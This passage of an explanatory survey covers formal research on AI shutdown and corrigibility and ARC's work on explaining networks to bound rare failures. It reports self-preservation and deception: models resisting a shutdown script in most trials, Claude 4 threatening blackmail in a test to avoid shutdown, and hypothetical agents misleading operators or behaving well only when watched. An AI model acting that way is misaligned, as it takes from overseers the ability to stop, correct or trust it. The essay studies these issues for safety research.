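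Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy. The grant covers many kinds of research, so it doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy has reversed Dewey's judgement on this kind.

### Why progress has been slow

Very few people have worked on these problems. One researcher estimated that, over a decade, MIRI employed an average of about four people with a public record of work on agent foundations. That is about 40 person-years, compared with Dearnaley's estimate of at least 3,000 for P versus NP. Hutter, Kosoy and others add too little to change the comparison much. Soares has argued that extra alignment researchers contribute little to an existing programme. Kosoy disagrees, and says her programme has many problems that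 people could work on in parallel.

More people would help less if the main difficulty is choosing the right definitions. Frontier AI models can now help prove theorems, and Resolution gives the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry, which an AI recently disproved. But Resolution also suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and says that models still lack the judgement of the best human researchers. Theorists can also go a long time without knowing whether a definition is good. Altair wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he expected even incremental results to take years, and a reader asked how he would know whether he was making real progress.

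The results so far suggest that the problem is hard. Theorists have removed idealisations one at a time, and their theories still assume things that no real agent has, such as unlimited computation or a world in which it can recover from every mistake. Nobody has combined the advances in one theory, let alone in a practical algorithm.

Neither a shortage of researchers nor the difficulty of the problem fully explains why this work has had so little contact with real systems. AIXI is more than 25 years old, and thousands of researchers now study trained networks. If these networks were close to ideal agents in some useful sense, one might expect someone to have used the theory to predict a surprising fact about one of them. Resolution itself acknowledges that no theory-focused non-profit has yet affected how developers train frontier models.

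The theorists ask how a perfect reasoner would behave, so they may have answered a different question from the one developers face, which is what a particular network will do. The answers could still converge if training pushes more capable systems towards ideal reasoning, as many theorists expect. Resolution can test this better than MIRI could, because it employs both people who study trained networks and people who study ideal agents. If they still can't predict anything new about a real model after several well-funded years, a shortage of people will no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

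## Attempts to define an AI that accepts being switched off

Some theorists have tried to define one property, an agent's willingness to let people switch it off, instead of ideal reasoning in general. This property is easy to describe, and in simple cases anyone can see whether an agent has it, so it is a good test of how much a formal definition adds.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted more than obedience. They thought that a corrigible agent should tolerate or assist correction, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. To make the problem manageable, they studied a single shutdown button and listed five requirements:

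1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive people or block the shutdown button. They rejected one obvious approach, penalising the agent for doing either, and compared it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception missed.

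### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A sufficiently intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

Soares and colleagues analysed this idea in a three-step model. The agent acts, people press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its programmers have written a normal utility function, *U*ₙ, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, *U*ₛ, which rewards the agent for stopping.

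It is difficult to choose how much value an agent should place on being shut down. Suppose an agent that runs a factory expects a value of 100 if it keeps working, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can mislead the operators, which cuts that chance to 10 per cent but lowers the value of continuing to work to 95. If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the operators alone has an expected value of 50 and misleading them has an expected value of 85.5. If shutdown is worth 200, leaving them alone has an expected value of 150. But if the agent can raise the chance of shutdown to 90 per cent by frightening the operators, with the same loss of 5 from the value of continuing, doing so has an expected value of 189.5.

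In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends building an agent that wants to be shut down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent without access to its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm to make people press it. Goldstein thinks this problem is less serious than it looks.

Utility indifference avoids both incentives by adding a correction to the shutdown utility. For each first action *a*, the correction is

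*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press; *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press; *a*].

The agent gets *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button and *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*) if somebody does. If the factory agent expects 100 from continuing and 20 from shutting down, the correction *f*(*a*) is 80, and it expects 100 either way. Misleading the operators now gives it 95 whether or not they press the button, so it doesn't mislead them. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any utility, however little, to change the probability of a press.

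They also showed that the agent is flawed because, until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody ever would. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and adding a stop command would lower its utility by 1. The programmers have foreseen this, so *U*ₛ imposes a penalty of a million if the machines keep running after a press. But the correction offsets the whole penalty. The agent expects a utility of 100 without the stop command, whether or not someone presses the button, and 99 with it, so it leaves the command out. For the same reason, it will not give up any utility to keep its own button working.

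The other failure is that the agent has an incentive to get itself shut down after bad news and to prevent people from shutting it down after good news. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction ensures that the agent expects 10 after a press as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press it.

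Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem. They considered the successor problem harder, because the requirements to build obedient successors and to otherwise pursue the normal goal conflict. An agent has to give up some of its goal to stay controllable, and the requirements don't specify how much. If staying controllable always came first, the agent might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. The meaning of "shut down" is also unclear. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could hurt people nearby, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

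### Making the agent unsure

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch working. Their robot wants whatever is good for a human but is uncertain what that is, so if she switches it off, it learns something about what is good for her.

The robot has a plan with an unknown value *U* to the human. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or tell her the plan and let her decide. If she always decides correctly, the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

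Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Asking first has an expected value of 6, because she will stop the plan if it is bad, so Δ is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

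But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, and the robot gives the plan a probability *p* of being good, where *p* is above one half, then asking is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Asking is therefore better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the robot defers only if, by its own estimate, the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the human is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the robot defers to her at *p* = 0.6 but acts without asking at *p* = 0.99.

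People would sometimes want an AI that its user cannot switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a very capable AI might regard adults in much the same way, and it might be mistaken. Designers can make the robot less certain of what the human wants, but a robot that is less certain than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many options. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

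Later work relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot can each have information that the other lacks. Suppose that each of them has a reading about the plan, that all four combinations are equally likely, and that the plan has these values:

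| | Human's reading is good | Human's reading is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's reading is good | 10 | 1 |
| Robot's reading is bad | 5 | −10 |

If the robot always asks, a human with a bad reading expects the plan to yield −4.5 and switches the robot off. The average result is 3.75. If the robot asks only when its own reading is bad and otherwise acts, the average rises to 4. The best joint strategy therefore has the robot bypass the human half the time, although both are rational and want the same thing. Giving the human more information can make the robot defer less.

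*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raised the more basic objection that the robot defers only if its uncertainty covers the thing it is wrong about. In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the bad outcome of the risky plan at 54 instead of −50. A robot with this error prefers the risky plan whatever the human tells it, so an off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No case is worth more than 2, so the human would do better never to use the robot.

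If programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can order the safe plan and switch the robot off when it disobeys. In 90 per cent of cases this is worth 1, and in the rest it is worth 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations where the switch works, a faulty robot will avoid them, and the expected value becomes negative again.

Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with the example of an AI that is uncertain how to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist people who tried to stop it from drugging anyone. Uncertainty helps an agent learn the details of a goal that its programmers described correctly, but people need an off switch mainly for when the description is wrong.

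### Leaving some outcomes unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the assumptions that make the problem hard. His version of the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of his theorems shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects after a press, and will try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. The assumptions include that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself, only about the results. Thornley also proved that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

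Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether the theorem covers the agents people should worry about. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it if he objects, so it drops it when he asks. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Thorstad also rejects part of the definition, because he sees nothing wrong with an AI encouraging people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. After more than ten years of formal work, researchers still disagree about which behaviour they want.

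Thornley accepts the theorem but avoids its condition by proposing an agent that neither prefers nor disprefers having its shutdown button pressed. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), the agent has preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. For example, a factory agent might prefer making 12 machines in one day to making 10, and making 60 in five days to making 50, but have no preference between any one-day outcome and any five-day outcome.

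Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If the agent considered 12 machines in one day exactly as good as either 60 or 50 in five days, it would have to consider 60 and 50 equally good. Its preferences must therefore be incomplete, whereas ordinary utility functions rank every pair of outcomes.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will stop the agent after one day. The agent can reduce that chance to 10 per cent by giving up 5 machines.

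| | Output if stopped after one day | Output if it runs for five days | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 12 | 60 | 36 |
| Block the button | 7 | 55 | 50.2 |

An agent that maximises average output blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent considers the two possible running times separately, and it doesn't block the button because blocking would leave it worse off in both cases. He proves that under some further conditions the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each running time is. It therefore won't give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown.

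But the agent may still interfere when doing so is useful for something else. Carey pointed out that an AI might find another use for the parts of its shutdown button. The factory agent would prefer to dismantle the button if that let it make one more machine at either length. The coin problem can also return, because the agent can improve its prospects on long trajectories by arranging a shutdown whenever things go badly. It also has no general reason to avoid creating helpers that resist shutdown. Defenders of the proposal reply that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide this behavior, so people would probably notice it and could train against it.

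Thorstad objects that such solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning the agents perform worse at their ordinary work. For example, if a breakdown counts as a shutdown, the agent won't give up any output for maintenance that would keep it running.

Unlike most of the theory of ideal agents, Thornley's proposal includes a way to train the property, which researchers have tried. They reduce an agent's reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. In a simplified version with ten rounds, an agent can earn 1 per round at either length, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier round of the same length. An agent that always chooses the long trajectory earns a total of 6.5, while one that chooses between the lengths at random earns 8.0 on average. Within each length, an agent still earns more by doing the task well.

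Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested the method on very simple agents in small grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks, including two small language models. After training, they put the language models in an unfamiliar situation where each could pay to influence when it was shut down.

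| Cullen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The training clearly carried over to new situations. But an agent that fits the definition would never pay, and Qwen still paid with an average probability of 0.30. At that probability, it would have a 97 per cent chance of paying at least once in ten independent occasions. Another edition, *Towards shutdownable agents*, applies the method to four other models, including one with 20 billion parameters. These models are still small, and the test measures what they choose in a described situation, not whether they would resist a real shutdown.

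### Ranking obedience first

Another approach is to make obedience outrank everything else. Nayebi (2025) argues in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no agent that maximises a single ordinary reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment, if the environments include both disasters that the reward mistakenly favours and ways to tamper with the reward. He replaces the single reward with five scores, which, in order of priority, reward the agent for waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

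The weights have to be far enough apart that the lower scores can't outweigh obedience. Suppose they are 20, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 40 points, because its first score changes from +1 to −1. It could gain at most 26 points from the other four scores, so it waits for approval. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, says only true things and otherwise does its task as well as possible.

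This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent gets its largest reward for waiting. The definition of truthfulness also requires only that each statement be true, so an agent could still persuade its operator with true but carefully selected reasons. To show that people benefit on balance, Nayebi assumes a vigilant human, who switches the agent off whenever her evidence suggests that letting it act would be worse. She may still approve a bad plan if the agent has selected that evidence to favor it.

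Nayebi's extension to learned scores and many rounds puts an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. It requires a limit on the error of the learned scores in every possible history, and tests can't establish such a limit for a large network. Given the constraints on the weights, the theorem also requires the agent to value each round less than a tenth as much as the one before. It therefore doesn't cover agents that make long plans, which are the ones people most want to be able to switch off. This fits Thornley's result that patience makes agents harder to shut down.

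The guarantee that people benefit is even weaker. As Nayebi states it, the bound is useful only if the agent's worst round is worth at least as much as the best possible round. This requires every round to be perfect, and the formula then allows no error. The theorem also assumes that every successor agent inherits the five scores exactly.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will eventually disobey. An agent could run any given program and disobey only if that program finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about agents designed to be easy to check.

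Some theorists think the different approaches have to be combined. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI assistant that handles shutdown safely must be uncertain about what people want, leave some outcomes unranked, and have some priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh. This claim is about an idealised assistant, and trained networks don't come with a list of preferences that anyone could check against it.

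### What language models do when told to stop

Researchers can, however, test how language models respond to a shutdown. In what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they were told that running it again would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

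Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the prompt said to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent of the time when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

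Thorstad concludes that the study is weak evidence of a danger. It used one task with no serious harm at stake, the original prompt gave models an assignment and no reason to abandon it, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. This is a reasonable reading of what the models were trying to do, but it is less reassuring about whether people can rely on them, because someone who needs to stop a system in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

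Thorstad also discusses a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The test shows that at least one model could invent a manipulative way to avoid shutdown, but not how often models would do so in real use.

All these tests used models from 2025, which newer systems have surpassed. They also cover only part of what Soares and colleagues asked for. The mathematics test measures whether a model obeys and whether it gets around a shutdown script. It doesn't measure whether a model would include a stop command in software it writes for other machines, or arrange its own shutdown by someone else after a disappointment. Few people would think to look for a model arranging its own shutdown from the phrase "lets us switch it off" alone.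 Researchers found this behaviour by attempting formal definitions, along with several other failures that are easy to miss in that phrase, and developers can test for each one. But nobody has yet shown that a capable trained system meets any of these definitions.

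## Attempts to explain a trained network well enough to bound its failures

To show that a trained network meets a definition, a researcher has to connect the definition to billions of learned numbers that nobody chose individually. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, in 2021, and its theorists have been looking for a precise way to do this ever since. They start with whatever network training produces, rather than defining an ideal agent, and try to explain its behaviour well enough to estimate how often it will do something terrible.

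### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 Christiano and his colleagues Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published a problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating doors and robotic arms. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence with the best-looking forecast. But a thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast video would then look perfect, even though a good predictor may well represent the theft somewhere in its calculations.

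ARC wanted to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. One translates the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, and nobody has reliable answers to train on in those cases.

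One researcher would propose a training method that favoured the translator, and another would invent a case in which it failed. For instance, developers could penalise complicated reporters. That fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating it is harder than imitating a person. ARC also paid $274,000 in prizes for proposals in 2022, but none of them worked in every case the researchers could imagine.

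It is just as hard to define what the predictor "knows". Suppose we say the predictor knows that the diamond is gone if somebody can read this fact off its internal activity. A clever enough reader could deduce the theft from the predictor's raw inputs, so this definition would credit the predictor with the reader's reasoning. If only simple readings count, a predictor that represents the vault as a vast number of particles, with no separate entry for "diamond", would not count as knowing about the theft even though it forecasts every consequence. A definition therefore needs a limit on how much work the reader may do, and nobody has found a limit that gives the right answer in both cases.

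The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which tries to avoid defining what a model "knows". In training, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond. If researchers had a full explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in ordinary cases, they could check whether the same explanation covers a new case. A photograph held in front of the camera would produce the same picture by a different mechanism, so the check would flag it. This still requires defining what counts as an explanation, which has also proved hard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by an ARC researcher, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that it is mostly on hold.

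### What a proof costs

A proof is one kind of explanation, and ARC once described its research as trying to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested how well the two can be combined in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

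"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove how accurate such a model is by trying them all. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. These models attend more to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof can use this to check only the hardest cases, in which the other numbers interfere most with the model's output. It can save more work by taking the worst case of each part of the calculation separately.

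| Method of proof | Accuracy it guarantees, on average | Arithmetic operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the hardest cases | 98% | 130 million |
| Also take the worst case of each part separately | 83% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 such strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. But even for this task, the guarantees became much weaker as the proofs got shorter.

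They traced much of the loss to small errors without any pattern. Suppose a simplified description of a network leaves out 10,000 tiny effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.001. If the signs are unrelated, the effects mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1. A proof can't assume this, so unless it checks the effects one by one, it has to allow for a total of 10, which could swamp the result. In a large network this happens in layer after layer. Trying every input is also impossible, since a language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,700 possible inputs.

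### Arguments that can be revised

In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues proposed a weaker standard, which they called a *heuristic argument*. It gives a best estimate, which further arguments can raise or lower. Its main rule, the presumption of independence, is to treat two things as unrelated until somebody points out how they are related.

Mathematicians already reason like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, there should be about 6,250 twin pairs below a million. Mathematicians then correct this estimate because the two are related. The chance that both are odd is 1/2, whereas independence implies 1/4, so the estimate doubles. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3, whereas independence implies 4/9, so the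 estimate then falls by a quarter.

| What the argument takes into account | Estimated twin pairs below 1 million |
|---|---|
| Only how common primes are | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 as well | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 3 as well | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 as well | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,250 |
| Actual number | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1 per cent of the true value, although nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many twin primes. The table also shows the drawback, since the second estimate is worse than the first and someone who stopped there would have had no warning.

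For a network, the calculation might estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take around 10¹⁸ tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities. If two of the conditions turn out to depend on the same feature of the input and always occur together, the estimate rises to 10⁻¹², a million times higher. The main danger for safety is therefore an overlooked connection, and a network trained under pressure to look safe might contain many.

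ARC therefore needs a reason to think that such connections can always be found. Its researchers believe that when a simple estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that can be stated briefly. In 2025 they published a precise version of this belief, the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of bits without losing information. A circuit that takes and returns 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, about 1,000 of their outputs would also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none would is less than 1 in 10^440. So if a circuit produces none, something about its design must prevent it.

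The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for each circuit with this strange feature, and accepts no explanation for at least 99 per cent of random circuits. The program may be wrong about a few circuits, so the claim is weaker than saying that every such fact has a short proof. Most complexity theorists believe that some of these facts have no short proof, so a researcher who insisted on proofs would probably have to give up on them. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

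### Estimating rare failures

ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Under its plan, developers would build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that slowly investigates each output. They would then search for the kinds of input most likely to trigger it, and train the model to make catastrophe less likely on those inputs. This requires measuring very small probabilities. If a model takes a billion actions a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means about one catastrophe a day. To rule out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence, developers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

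Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, both then at ARC, tested several methods for estimating the probability of outputs so rare that 65,536 random inputs would usually produce none. They used small language models with one to four layers. ARC's preferred method fitted a probability distribution to the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculated how often more extreme activity would produce the rare output. A rival method, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the output likely and corrected for that selection. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that the methods that used the network's internal activity beat naive sampling, but importance sampling did better still.

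This is awkward for ARC because developers already search for bad inputs. The search should work less well if nothing guides it towards the trigger. For example, a model might misbehave only when it reads a particular password of 20 random letters, and a guess with 19 correct letters might look no more promising than any other. The study doesn't show that ARC's method would do better in that case.

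### The matching sampling principle

The team then moved to simpler networks and a more definite goal. Averaging a network's output over *N* random inputs gives an estimate of its mean output, with an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by *N*. According to the *matching sampling principle*, every kind of network has a "mechanistic" method that is at least as accurate in about the same computing time. The method uses the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, which can be about as long as the list of weights.

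ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic method must never assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it returns 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Extrapolating from those tests would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic method would give 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.0001, until someone supplied a reason to expect the same result on other inputs. This rule is sensible for a network that may have learned to behave well whenever people are likely to be looking, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

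The first statement of the principle allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer. ARC ruled this out by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. In another version, which would matter more in practice, a second program monitors the training and builds the explanation as the network learns, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC's researcher thinks that monitoring the training is probably necessary, because cryptographers believe that a finished program could be scrambled so thoroughly that no one could learn more from its code than from its behaviour.

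The best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a fixed function to each sum, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating the average output of such a network without running any inputs through it.

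A single unit shows why this can save work. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it replaces negative numbers with zero, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), about 0.399. To get a typical error of 0.001 by sampling, you would need about 340,000 samples. The method applies this idea to whole layers:

1. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs.
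2. It calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the sums that enter the first layer.
3. It uses a series approximation to calculate how the layer's fixed function changes these.
4. It repeats this for each layer, and finally reads off the average output.

After the first layer, the values no longer exactly follow a normal distribution. The method corrects for this with *cumulants*, which measure relationships among three or more units. Tracking larger groups of units gives a better estimate but takes longer.

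Wu and colleagues proved that when the required error is small enough, their method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width, the number of units in each layer. The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers and a polynomial as the fixed function. They also tested networks 256 units wide that replace negative numbers with zero. With the same number of arithmetic operations, the error was about 1,000 times smaller than with sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons don't measure running time, most of which the present code spends on side calculations that add little to the operation count.

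The method did particularly well on rare events. The team used it to estimate how often an output unit would exceed a high threshold, and compared it with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling becomes worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700, but the method's typical error was still below 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer.

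But these networks are untrained, with random weights, so the relationships the method ignores are probably small. Training can make those relationships large, and ARC doesn't expect the method to work unchanged on trained networks. Wu and colleagues also don't know whether anyone can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required error is very small. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC has since started a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

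ARC has made some progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained. Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest fully trained networks to its own standard. One of its test cases is a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

### Matolcsi's doubts

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. With ARC's support, he published a detailed account of the obstacles. He thinks the work may produce a useful technique, but doubts it will solve a large part of alignment.

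Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that a network has picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the model explains why, because the reasons lie in American history. Any explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if the explanation can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it won't expose a model that behaves well only to win trust. He saw no clear way to separate the two cases.

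At the time, ARC planned to give the search for explanations a limited budget and reward it for explaining what mattered most. Matolcsi thought this could go badly wrong. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two facts. A search for the best explanation might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which played no part in the model's behaviour, and never find the deception.

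He also pointed out that much of an AI's success depends on things outside it, such as search engines and people. We often explain such things by their purposes. For example, we might say there will be food in the shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. But "a competent AI is trying to make the camera show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the diamond is safe or stolen.

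Christiano answered in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain every purely computational fact about a system. In chess, for instance, it would no longer accept the value of a queen as a brute fact, but would try to calculate from the rules and the players' programs how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning. Unimportant details no longer take up space in the explanation, because the estimator handles them when it has computing time to spare. ARC would allow brute facts only about data from the outside world, and would prefer simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not settle on it.

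This is a clearer answer than ARC had before, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the task larger. It also hasn't been tested, because testing it requires explanations of trained networks. Another ARC researcher first hoped to postpone dealing with real-world data, but then agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use of the theory could avoid such data. Christiano also says that ARC's methods don't guarantee that an AI built by another AI will be aligned.

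Readers have also objected that even a perfect account of a network's calculations wouldn't reveal which of its effects are bad. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful or negligent depending on what the person wanted, which the weights don't contain. Christiano partially answers this by using the estimator to calculate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even though the explanation doesn't contain the word "trying". He concedes that this fails if the model could deceive the investigators too, which is the same problem as in the photograph example.

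### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 after working on AI evaluation for the US government, which he still advises. Earlier, he led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and helped devise debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee.

Christiano puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. By "break down" he means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. A commenter took the estimate to imply a 70 to 80 per cent chance that existing methods will work, and objected that they don't align even today's models. Christiano accepted the figure but not that reading of it. The 70 to 80 per cent covers cases where existing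 methods, pushed much harder than they are now, could in principle prevent a takeover until AI is broadly superhuman. He agrees that today's models don't do what people intend, and his figure is not a prediction that developers will apply the methods well enough.

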